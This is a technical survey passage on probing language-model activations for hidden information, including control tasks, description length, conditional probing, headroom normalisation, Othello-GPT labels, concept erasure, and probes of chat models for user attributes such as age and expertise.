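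Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between the network's contribution and the probe's. A probe's cross-entropy includes the probe's own error, so it can be low because the activations contain much information or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely. A researcher comparing two networks' scores therefore has to consider whether one probe fitted better than the other. But a close fit cannot create information that the activations lack, so Pimentel and colleagues are right on the question of whether information is present.

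Hewitt and Liang are right that people often want to know something other than whether information is present. In one comparison, they built a baseline by running ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. An MLP predicted parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from this baseline and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer. By the usual standard that is a null result, but it does not show that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. A linear probe also had similar accuracy on both, 96.3% on the baseline and 96.6% on ELMo, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the baseline and 31.4 on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes of the untrained network rely more on recognising words, while probes of ELMo must use something that the network has computed.

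Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They think the tie between the MLPs shows that the researchers needed a better probe, and that the linear result shows only that ELMo may make the information more accessible. They concede that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but say that nobody had yet defined it rigorously. Neither side takes the tie as evidence that the information is absent, and they disagree largely about whether a probe should measure what is present or what the network has made usable.

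The auditor should choose a powerful probe, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, because her main risk is missing a user model that is there. If the probe succeeds, she can then use a control task to check whether it did so by recognising exercises. If it fails, she has no reason to switch to a more selective one.

### A probe that passed one control and failed another

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to the method Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which keeps the labels and replaces the activations with a simpler representation, such as fastText vectors. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria. The rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as close agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy, two standard ways of scoring the same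 probes, correlated about as weakly.

Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This can't be strictly true, since the activations identify the word and the word determines its label. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) encountered the consequences in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, a text input containing a sentence, a separator and the word to classify, instead of attaching a classifier to the model. They placed 200 trained vectors before this input to steer the model towards answering with a label, and kept GPT-2's own weights fixed.

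To find out how much each method learns by itself, the researchers repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. They then gave every word a random tag and ran both networks again.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Control tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
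| MLP probe | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

On the random network, prompting barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always giving the most common tag, so it appeared to learn almost nothing by itself. But on the control task, prompting reached 74.48% on random tags in the trained network, which made it the least selective of the three methods.

The last column resolves the contradiction. Control accuracy fell for every method when Li and colleagues randomised the weights, so it depends partly on the network. A trained network makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their tags. Low selectivity can therefore be due to the network as well as the probe.

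Random networks are also an imperfect test, since a method can fail on them because it needs a working network. Prompting, for example, works through the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise of random layers may prevent it from learning.

### Description length and conditional probing

Two later methods avoid having to choose a probe for its weakness. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent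 so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first portion, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations),

where the sum runs over the remaining examples and p is always the probability from the latest probe trained before that example. The code is short if the probe becomes accurate early.

On ELMo's first layer, a standard MLP scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on control tags, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the control tags took 515. At ELMo's input layer, the MLP scored lower on the real tags than on the control tags, 93.7% against 96.3%, so its selectivity was negative, but the real tags still took only 173 kilobits and the control tags 302. Voita and Titov found that code length was more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs. Researchers still use the code-length method,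 and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to implement it.

Code length gives the auditor another lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the labels. Without the activations, it takes 2,000 bits to encode the labels of 2,000 conversations, half from novices and half from experts. The average saving per conversation from using the activations cannot exceed the mutual information. If she saves nothing, she has learned that her probe found no regularity with the data she had, which would also happen if the attribute took many examples to learn.

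Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as a probe that sees only the words, from the score on the activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this can give a negative result even when the activations contain something the baseline lacks, a fault that conditional probing corrects.

Suppose that simple word counts reveal the level of 60 out of 100 users, while the activations reveal the level of the other 40 and nothing about the first 60. With guesses for the rest, the word counts score 80% and the activations 70%. Subtraction gives −10 points, although the activations supply exactly the information that the word counts lack. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and activations together:

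gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline).

In the example, the combined probe scores 100% and the gain is 20 points. If the scores are negative cross-entropies and each probe is the best in its class, the gain equals the usable information that the activations add to the baseline.

The correction changed a published account of where networks keep grammatical information. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, subtracting the baseline suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the portion not already available from the words themselves persists much deeper into the network.

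This method still depends on the class of probes, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the attribute. In the exclusive-or example, adding the other activation to a baseline of the topic would provide a full bit of information with an MLP and none with a linear probe.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A baseline shows how much of a score simple features could explain, but not how high the score could have been. In the single-author preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every score with both the baseline and the highest score possible. The score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity T that a predictor accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

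Let O be a restricted part of the input, chosen by the researcher, and let I be the full input. The *floor* is the best R² that any predictor can reach from O, and the *ceiling* is the best that any can reach from I:

ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T|I)] / Var(T).

No probe can beat the ceiling, because the network computes its activations from the input. The difference between ceiling and floor is the *headroom*. If a probe of the activations reaches R_H², its normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

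U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²) / (ρ_I² − ρ_O²).

For an attribute with categories, Garg uses accuracy in place of R².

The floor can be high. Other researchers had reported that Llama-2's activations represent the coordinates of places. Garg found that short letter sequences in place names worldwide predict those coordinates with an R² of 0.61. The probes of Llama-2 still recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above this floor. For locations within New York City, however, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so those scores were not evidence that the model had a map of the city.

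A probe can score below the floor even when the activations add something to O. In the example with 100 users, the floor is 80%, the ceiling is 100% and the probe scores 70%, so U_H is −0.5. Garg also gives a conditional version, which replaces R_H² with the score of a probe that sees both O and the activations, and which equals 1 in the example. An auditor who wants to claim that a network lacks a user model should use the conditional version, because the ordinary one gives activations a lower score for lacking information that is already in O.

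### A lower score with the same share of headroom

Garg tested the idea on small transformers whose task was to combine the results of several scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate xᵢ of a common effect μ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the study's own imprecision. The true effects also differ from study to study by an amount τ², which the network never sees. The estimates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σᵢ² + τ², so the right weight for each study is

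wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²).

To weight the studies well, the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter, much as an assistant would have to infer a user's expertise from the wording of a question. Garg probed the activations for the logarithm of the total weight, log Σwᵢ. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling used the estimates as well. Garg had generated the data and could therefore compute both limits exactly.

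The networks trained on data in which hidden differences between studies usually caused more variation than sampling did. Garg then tested them on data dominated by sampling variance. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 in the largest network, and the prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest. The representation appeared to have broken down.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
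|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The ceiling had fallen by almost half because noisier studies reveal less about τ². The activations still contained about the same share of the information available in the input. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this. With linear probes, the gain over the floor dropped from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom shrank proportionally, so the conditional share stayed at 0.95.

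Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. The target may stop depending on the hidden variable, in which case the floor rises towards the ceiling. Or the input may stop revealing the hidden variable, and the ceiling then falls towards the floor. For this second case there is a bound. If X is the part of the input outside O, Z is the hidden variable, and T varies by at most M as Z changes, then

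headroom ≤ M² · I(X;Z|O) / (2 Var(T)),

with the information measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). In the experiment, most of the loss came from the falling ceiling.

These transformers had fewer than 800,000 parameters, and nobody can compute exact limits for real conversations. But the experiment shows that a probe's score can drop sharply even when the network has become no worse at representing what its input reveals.

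### The ceiling for the mathematics assistant

If the auditor codes novices as 0 and experts as 1, in equal numbers, then M is 1 and Var(T) is 1/4. With O empty, the bound limits the headroom to twice the information in the messages, measured in nats. If users mostly paste in textbook exercises, and their messages contain only 0.01 bits about their level, no probe could reach an R² above about 0.014 or an accuracy above about 56%. A probe would fail on such messages with almost any network, including one that models its users in detail whenever they reveal something about themselves.

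Now suppose that the topic of the exercise predicts the user's level with 51% accuracy and the full message predicts it with 53%. A probe with 52% accuracy has closed half the gap. But with 10,000 conversations its accuracy is uncertain by about a point either way, so the true share could be anything from none to all of it. In a second set of conversations, users explain where they got stuck, and the topic predicts their level with 60% accuracy and the full message with 90%. A probe with 62% accuracy there has closed only 7% of the gap. This is much better evidence that such probes can't extract most of what the messages reveal, even though the raw score is ten points higher.

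The auditor doesn't know the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy possible from the text alone, but she can show that it is high. If experienced teachers, or a classifier trained on the text, identify the user's level in 90% of fresh conversations, the ceiling is at least 90%. If every reader also fails, she can't tell whether the messages contain no evidence of the user's level or her readers missed that evidence.

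A researcher claiming that a network lacks a representation should not simply assume a ceiling of 100%, as Garg does for most published probes of language models. That assumption is cautious when the aim is to show that a network represents something, since it can only lower the share of headroom recovered. But it can also exaggerate how much a failed probe could have found, which makes the claim of absence look stronger than it is.

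## Experiments in which a probe missed information that was present

When a probe fails on a chat assistant, the auditor has no independent way to check whether the network holds the information. Researchers who study simpler systems sometimes do, either because they gave the network a task that requires the information or because they later extracted it from the same activations with another method. Such checks have shown that some null results were false.

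### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The network was never given the board itself. To test whether it tracked the board anyway, they trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear probes did much better, so the network seemed to encode the board in a nonlinear form.

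In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead labelled each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly.

Garg repeated the comparison in 2026 and added a baseline as a floor. The baseline assigned each disc to the player who had placed it and ignored all later flips. The highest possible score is 1, because the moves determine the board.

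| Labels | Reader | Accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Floor: placement without flips | 0.80 | 0 |
| Black, white, empty | Linear probe | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe | about 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Floor: placement without flips | 0.81 | 0 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe had learned almost nothing about colour, although its score of 0.74 was well above the 0.46 from always guessing the most common label. Over a full game of 60 moves, about 46% of squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 0.73.

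The reason is simple. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is

c = m · t.

The activations encode m along a single direction. A high value means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. A linear probe for disc colour has to use the same weights on both players' turns, so the two cases cancel. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the player's turn in place of the topic.

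A move is legal if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs. Encoding ownership ("mine" and "theirs") rather than colour lets the network use one version of this rule for both players, instead of a separate version for each.

The nonlinear probe also missed much of the information that was present. Because the players almost always alternate, the number of moves so far gives the turn. An ideal reader could multiply the turn by the owner to get the colour, and would score about 0.99. Most of the gap between the nonlinear probe's 0.89 and perfect accuracy therefore came from the probe.

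With only the linear probe and the black-and-white labels, a careful researcher might have been more confident than a careless one in the wrong conclusion that the network ignores flips, because the probe scored 0.74 against a floor of 0.80. Garg is right that disc placement accounts for that probe's accuracy, but this is a fact about the probe and its labels, not about the network. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the information. When they changed a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

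### Users described relative to the task or the assistant

An auditor's labels usually describe people in absolute terms, such as novice or expert, doctor or lawyer. The relation between a person and the question may be more useful to a network trained to give suitable answers. Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction partly reflected this relation, since activations lay further toward the expert end when a user's profession fitted the question.

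Suppose an assistant represents only whether a question falls within the user's field, and an auditor trains a probe to tell doctors from lawyers. If each group asks medical and legal questions equally often, half of each group's questions will be in their field. The probe will then score 50%, no matter how many conversations she collects. A nonlinear probe will do no better unless the same activations also encode the question's topic.

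The relation may also be between the user and the assistant. Suppose a mathematics assistant tells some users that a lemma is true and others that it is false, then represents whether each user agrees. The auditor labels users by whether they believe the lemma. Belief is the product of the assistant's claim and the user's agreement, just as colour is the product of turn and ownership. If the assistant makes each claim equally often and users agree with each equally often, a linear probe for belief will fail while one for agreement succeeds. Agreement is also the more worrying attribute here, because the assistant could use it to settle on arguments that users accept.

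As with exclusive-or, the auditor would have to suspect such a relation before she could test for it. An Othello board has few sensible descriptions, yet the first group of researchers missed the one the network used, and a second group had to find it. A person's relation to a conversation can be described in far more ways.

### Encodings that no single direction captures

Linear probes are popular largely because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode each feature as a direction in activation space. Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single running state, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored tokens from different positions along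 the same directions but at different orders of magnitude, so no separate linear subspace held the token at a given position. Larger networks learned linear codes for the same task.

A code with a single activation shows why a linear probe fails here. Let x₁ be −1 for algebra and +1 for geometry, let x₂ be −1 for novices and +1 for experts, and let the activation be

a = x₁ + 0.1 · x₂.

If all four combinations are equally common, the activation takes these values:

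- novice in algebra: −1.1
- expert in algebra: −0.9
- novice in geometry: 0.9
- expert in geometry: 1.1

The activation completely determines the user's level, but the best linear probe can only give everyone in geometry a probability of about 55% of being an expert and everyone in algebra about 45%. It gains 0.007 bits and classifies exactly half of the users correctly. A reader that rounds the activation to −1 or +1, subtracts the result and uses the sign of the remainder is always right. A weighted sum cannot do this because it cannot remove the rounded value to isolate the remainder.

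Some features need more than one dimension to represent them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Their interventions showed that models use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

Whether a linear probe fails on a circular representation depends on what it is trained to predict. If seven days are spaced evenly around a perfect circle, a linear probe that predicts the day's number, from 0 to 6, can reach an R² of at most 0.66, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0 between neighbouring points. A linear probe that predicts the two coordinates on the circle can reach 1. An auditor could meet the same problem with a cyclical attribute such as the user's local time of day. A linear probe for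 the hour would understate what the activations contain, even though another linear probe could recover the circle's coordinates perfectly.

Information may also be spread across a conversation so that no single token reveals much. Suppose that the average reading along some direction differs between novices and experts by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 400 tokens, with independent noise at each token. A probe on any one token will be 52% accurate. A probe that averages all 400 readings will be 84% accurate, because averaging cuts the noise by a factor of 20 and leaves the difference intact. Real tokens are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. But the network's attention heads can combine evidence across tokens in a similar way, so an auditor who tests each token separately could get 400 weak results from a network that has enough information to tell the groups apart.

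Averaging fails in the opposite case, when only one token carries the information. If one token out of 400, perhaps a misused technical term, separates the groups by four standard deviations and the rest contain only noise, a probe on that token scores 98%, while a probe on the average of all 400 scores only 54%. The auditor therefore needs probes that can weight tokens differently, and enough data to train them.

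Other features can obscure a faint one even at the right token. Networks can represent more features than they have activations by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Suppose 5,120 activations hold an expertise feature, and each conversation also activates a different set of 100 other features in random directions, each ten times as strong. The interference along the expertise direction then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(100/5,120), or 1.4 times the strength of the expertise signal. Reading expertise from that direction is about 76% accurate. A trained probe can adjust its weights to cancel some of the interference, but it has to learn those adjustments from labelled examples, and it cannot cancel all the interference if the overlapping features outnumber the activations.

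A network may treat novices and experts differently without any internal variable for expertise. In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a chess program's designer who says that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description is useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board, yet the program's code contains no explicit rule to bring the queen out early. The habit results from many other parts working together. Similarly, an assistant could add a definition when a reader misuses a term, add a picture when the reader asks for intuition, and skip a step when the reader uses standard notation. Its answers would suit the reader although it never combined these cues into an estimate of the reader's level. A probe might fail because each cue is rare, or succeed by adding the cues up itself. In both cases the assistant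 would have information about the person that shapes its output, which is enough for a user model as defined here, but a search for one expertise variable could miss it.

### Guardedness and linear erasure

Concept erasure is another way to test null results. Researchers take activations that let a probe detect an attribute such as gender, change them until the probe fails, and then try to recover the attribute by other methods. If one of them succeeds, the probe's failure was a false negative.

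Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define the aim of erasure in terms of usable information. A transformation h guards the activations R against an attribute U, for a class of predictors V and a tolerance ε, if

I_V(h(R) → U) < ε.

In words, no predictor in the class gains more than a negligible amount from the changed activations.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version based on accuracy, because a probe can score poorly on cross-entropy and well on accuracy. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, close to a null result, but classifies every case correctly. A linear probe that was free to increase its weights would become more confident, but a strong penalty on large weights could prevent this. An auditor who reports only one of the two scores could miss such a case.

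*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact test for linear predictors by proving that activations are linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average activations. The proof of the "if" part generalises the argument for exclusive-or. If these averages are equal, the convexity of the loss means that a linear predictor does no better than one that ignores its input. For the converse, suppose that ignoring the input is already optimal under cross-entropy. The loss then has zero slope with respect to the predictor's weights, which forces the group averages to be equal.

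The erasure method follows from this test. It replaces activations x by

r(x) = x − M⁺PM(x − μ),

where M rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the attribute, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits that achieve guardedness, this one changes the activations least on average. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, they removed only 17 dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it uses. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing.

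A failed linear probe rules out a kind of encoding that language models rely on heavily, at least for grammar. When Belrose and colleagues erased linearly readable part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

Information that a linear probe cannot detect can still affect a network's output. In a second experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than by guessing. The erasure reduced the gap between women and men in how well a classifier recognised their professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. The erasure makes the average activations for women and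 men equal across all biographies, but the averages can still differ within a profession, such as among nurses or surgeons.

Belrose and colleagues claim only that linear erasure protects against linear readers. They conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear reader without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They also leave open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. They note that, in the worst case, a network could encrypt the attribute so that no feasible reader could find it.

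### How a softmax recovers an erased attribute

Ravfogel and colleagues show that linear erasure just before a network's output layer does not guarantee that the attribute stays out of the output. Some researchers had assumed it would, because that layer is linear too. The layer computes one score for each possible output, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, but choosing the most probable output is a nonlinear step.

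Their example has two activations and four clusters of people, one in each quadrant of the plane. Clusters in opposite quadrants share the same gender, so a linear probe can learn nothing. Now take a classifier with four outputs and the weight vectors

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1), α(1, −1).

When α is large, the first model predicts each person's quadrant with near certainty. A second linear model can then determine the person's gender from that prediction alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same construction works whenever a set of flat boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one gender.

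They then tested the idea on BERT's activations for the biographies. After erasure, ordinary linear classifiers predicted gender at most two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. The researchers next trained a softmax classifier together with a second model that learned to infer gender from the classifier's chosen label. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered almost all the gender information.

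This shows only that such a classifier exists, because the researchers trained it so that its labels would reveal gender. In a related test with pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to predict the profession leaked much less. But a language model's output layer is a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens, which is more than enough for the same construction. So even at the last layer, a failed linear probe does not guarantee that the model's choice of words is independent of the user.

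Ravfogel and colleagues prove a guarantee for decisions with only two outcomes. Suppose that novices and experts are equally common and that no linear probe on the activations can exceed 52% accuracy. If a yes-or-no decision depends on whether a weighted sum of those activations passes a threshold, the rate of "yes" can differ between the groups by at most four percentage points. If it differed by more, an auditor could use the decision itself as a probe, guessing "expert" for one answer and "novice" for the other, and exceed 52% accuracy. This bound covers only one kind of use, and it requires the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, which a single trained probe may fall short of.

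### Multilayer probes at chance

Using nonlinear probes, the obvious response to these results, does not always solve the problem. An MLP with enough intermediate units can approximate almost any function, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports a case in which an MLP's failure did not establish that the information was absent.

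They were developing an erasure method meant to withstand nonlinear readers. To test it, they trained an MLP with two hidden layers three times from different random starts, and a support vector machine with seven different settings. The support vector machine compares each new activation pattern x with training patterns x′, using the similarity

exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

and the most similar patterns have most influence on its decision. With γ set to 10, the highest value they tried, similarity falls off quickly and the machine can follow very fine structure in the data.

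One trial used a large encoder to erase the attribute in a single step, without the full method's repeated refinement. All the MLPs then performed at chance, but the support vector machine with γ = 10 still classified about 80% of cases correctly.

Akbari and colleagues then compressed the erased activations to fewer dimensions and retrained the MLPs, which now did about as well as the support vector machine. Compression cannot add information about the attribute, so the information must have been there when the MLPs first failed. Akbari and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the difficulty of training the probes. Some MLPs of the same kind could have recovered the attribute, but training had not found one. Repeating the training from three random starts did not reveal the problem, because all three runs failed.

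The full method fares much better. It reduces the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which for n examples equals

tr(KHLH) / n².

K holds the similarities between all pairs of activation patterns, L holds those between their labels, and H subtracts the averages. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, the criterion is zero only if the activations and the attribute are statistically independent. After repeated rounds of erasure, all the standard attackers scored close to chance, and neither a deeper MLP nor random forests did better. The same attackers had scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance against the best earlier methods.

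Akbari and colleagues conclude that their method achieves full erasure. Their case is stronger than a list of failed probes, because the method directly targets many forms of dependence at once. But they assume that any dependence is smooth, so one that is too jagged could survive both the erasure and the tests. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable with finite data, because a sufficiently jagged function can link two unrelated variables in any sample.

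They also suggest checking accuracy on the training data. If a flexible probe cannot fit even the examples it was trained on, they take this as evidence that the groups now overlap. In their experiments, the training accuracy of an MLP with five hidden layers fell almost to chance as the erasure progressed.

An auditor of an ordinary chat model should interpret a probe's failure to fit its training data differently, because nobody has deliberately merged the model's activations. Different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so a flexible enough classifier could memorise the labels of any sample without repeated prompts. If her MLP fails to fit its own training data, it is either too small or badly trained, and she can conclude little about the network from its failure on new conversations.

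### Probes that rely on correlated features

The probes described so far failed to extract an attribute that was present. A probe may also base its predictions on other features that correlate with the attribute, in which case its score is a poor guide to whether the attribute's own features are present or in use. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can happen even under ideal conditions.

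They divide the activations into features that change when the attribute changes and features that serve the network's main task. They assume that the first group is enough for perfect accuracy, so the probe doesn't need the second. The probe is linear and maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. Training long enough on separable data with the usual logistic loss leads to the same solution.

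Suppose that the nearest examples lie at +1 and −1 on the attribute's feature, and at +0.5 and −0.5 on a task feature. A clean probe, which uses only the attribute's feature, has a margin of 1. A probe that also gives the task feature half as much weight has a margin of √1.25, or about 1.12. Examples further from the boundary are far enough away that they don't limit the margin. Training that maximizes the margin therefore selects the second probe, although both classify every example correctly. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the task features separate the groups among the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary.

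Erasing an attribute by removing the probe's direction therefore damages the task features and may leave some of the attribute behind. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words in sentences and made sure it ignored sentence length. They then used iterative nullspace projection to erase length. Since the classifier did not use length, its accuracy should have stayed the same, but it eventually fell to 50%. Partway through the erasure, the classifier had become sensitive to length. A researcher who took the drop in accuracy as evidence of use would have wrongly concluded that the original classifier relied on length.

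A probe can also fail to detect an attribute that the network uses. In adversarial removal, a network learns a representation that supports its main task while a probe for an unwanted attribute fails. Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which the main task is to predict profession and the unwanted attribute is gender. The representation is a single number that can combine profession and gender in different proportions. One version ignores gender and another depends on it. Both predict profession perfectly, but training moves toward the version that depends on gender because its margin for profession is larger. The gender probe scores 50% on both versions, so its failure doesn't show whether the classifier uses gender.

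The theorems assume fixed activations and simple linear classifiers, but experiments with the language model RoBERTa showed the same difficulties without those assumptions. In one experiment, the model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". After adversarial removal, the negation probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that was higher when negation and contradiction were more strongly correlated. A probe could reach that level from the task features alone, so its accuracy could not show whether the removal had worked. A separate test, on examples where the usual correlation did not hold, showed that the classifier still relied on negation.

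Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier known to ignore the attribute. If the method makes that classifier start using the attribute, the method has failed, regardless of a probe's results afterwards.

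## Probes for user attributes in chat models

Researchers who probe chat models for user attributes cannot work out the correct labels from the text, as they can work out an Othello board from the moves, so their results depend heavily on what kind of users they study. In some studies a language model plays the user, and in others templates supply stereotyped remarks. The most recent work uses real people who reported their own age, education and other attributes, and probes did far worse on them.

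### Role-played users

Chen and colleagues set the pattern for probing chat models for user attributes in their 2024 dashboard study. Labelled conversations with real users were scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. They trained two kinds of linear probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B. *Reading* probes used activations from the end of an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and *control* probes used activations from the end of the user's message. The reading probes were right in 94% to 98% of conversations and the control probes in 91% to 96%.

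Having to complete the added sentence may cause the network to infer the user's age, so a probe that succeeds there does not show that the network would infer it while answering an ordinary question. The control probe is therefore the better guide to what the network represents without that prompt. The added sentence is still useful to an auditor who hopes to show that the network lacks a model of its user, because a probe that fails even with this help is somewhat more informative than one that fails without it.

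### What word counts predict

Garg measured how much of this accuracy could be achieved from the text alone, using a simple classifier whose only inputs were how often words, word pairs and short runs of letters occurred in each conversation. The classifier's accuracy was the baseline.

| Attribute | Commonest group (%) | Word counts (%) | Reading probe (%) | Control probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
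| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

Every reading probe scored within the 95% confidence interval of the word-count classifier's score, and every control probe scored below that classifier. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote. The probes also had little room to do better, since a perfect probe for age would have beaten word counts by only two percentage points.

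Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model. A linear probe may simply have added up the words that the classifier counted, but a network may well infer a user's age from such words, as a person would on hearing about someone's grandchildren.

When Garg trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Garg infers that the classifier had relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. This fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 93% and 97%, but not for gender, where it reached only 77%. On these figures, the male and female users in Llama-2-Chat's conversations were hard to tell apart whichever model wrote the training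 examples.

Garg adds that a test for a user model would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. If the wording literally revealed nothing about the attribute, the test could not work, because the network computes its activations only from the wording. The test instead needs conversations from which a careful reader could infer the attribute but word counts could not. For example, someone who asks whether a proof really needs its third assumption shows expertise through the point of the question, even though a novice might use the same vocabulary.

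### Steering and causal mediation

Researchers can also steer a network as Fuentes and Mueller did, but with a probe's weights in place of a difference between averages. If w is the weight vector for a group, such as older adults, they add a multiple of it at several layers while the network answers:

a′ = a + N·w,

where N sets the strength. Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat with the control probes, although these were the less accurate kind. They reported that the model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it took to be men than to those it took to be women.

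*What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), by the same group, Chen, Wu and colleagues, extended this to a causal mediation analysis of several open chat models. This kind of analysis divides an effect into the steps that produce it. The first step runs from the user's attributes to the activations. The researchers measured it with linear probes, and by deleting single words from a user's message to see how much the probe's prediction changed. The second step runs from the activations to the answer, and they measured it by steering the models on 120 requests. Steering had the same effects on the answers as stating the information about the user in the prompt. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the models suggested increasingly expensive items.

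Garg's floor does not apply to the steering results. Text that differs from user to user can account for a probe's score, but steering changes only the activations and keeps the request the same, so the change in the answers must come from the activations. The gradual rise in prices is also evidence that steering does more than disrupt the network, since disruption would be unlikely to produce an orderly change in the expected direction.

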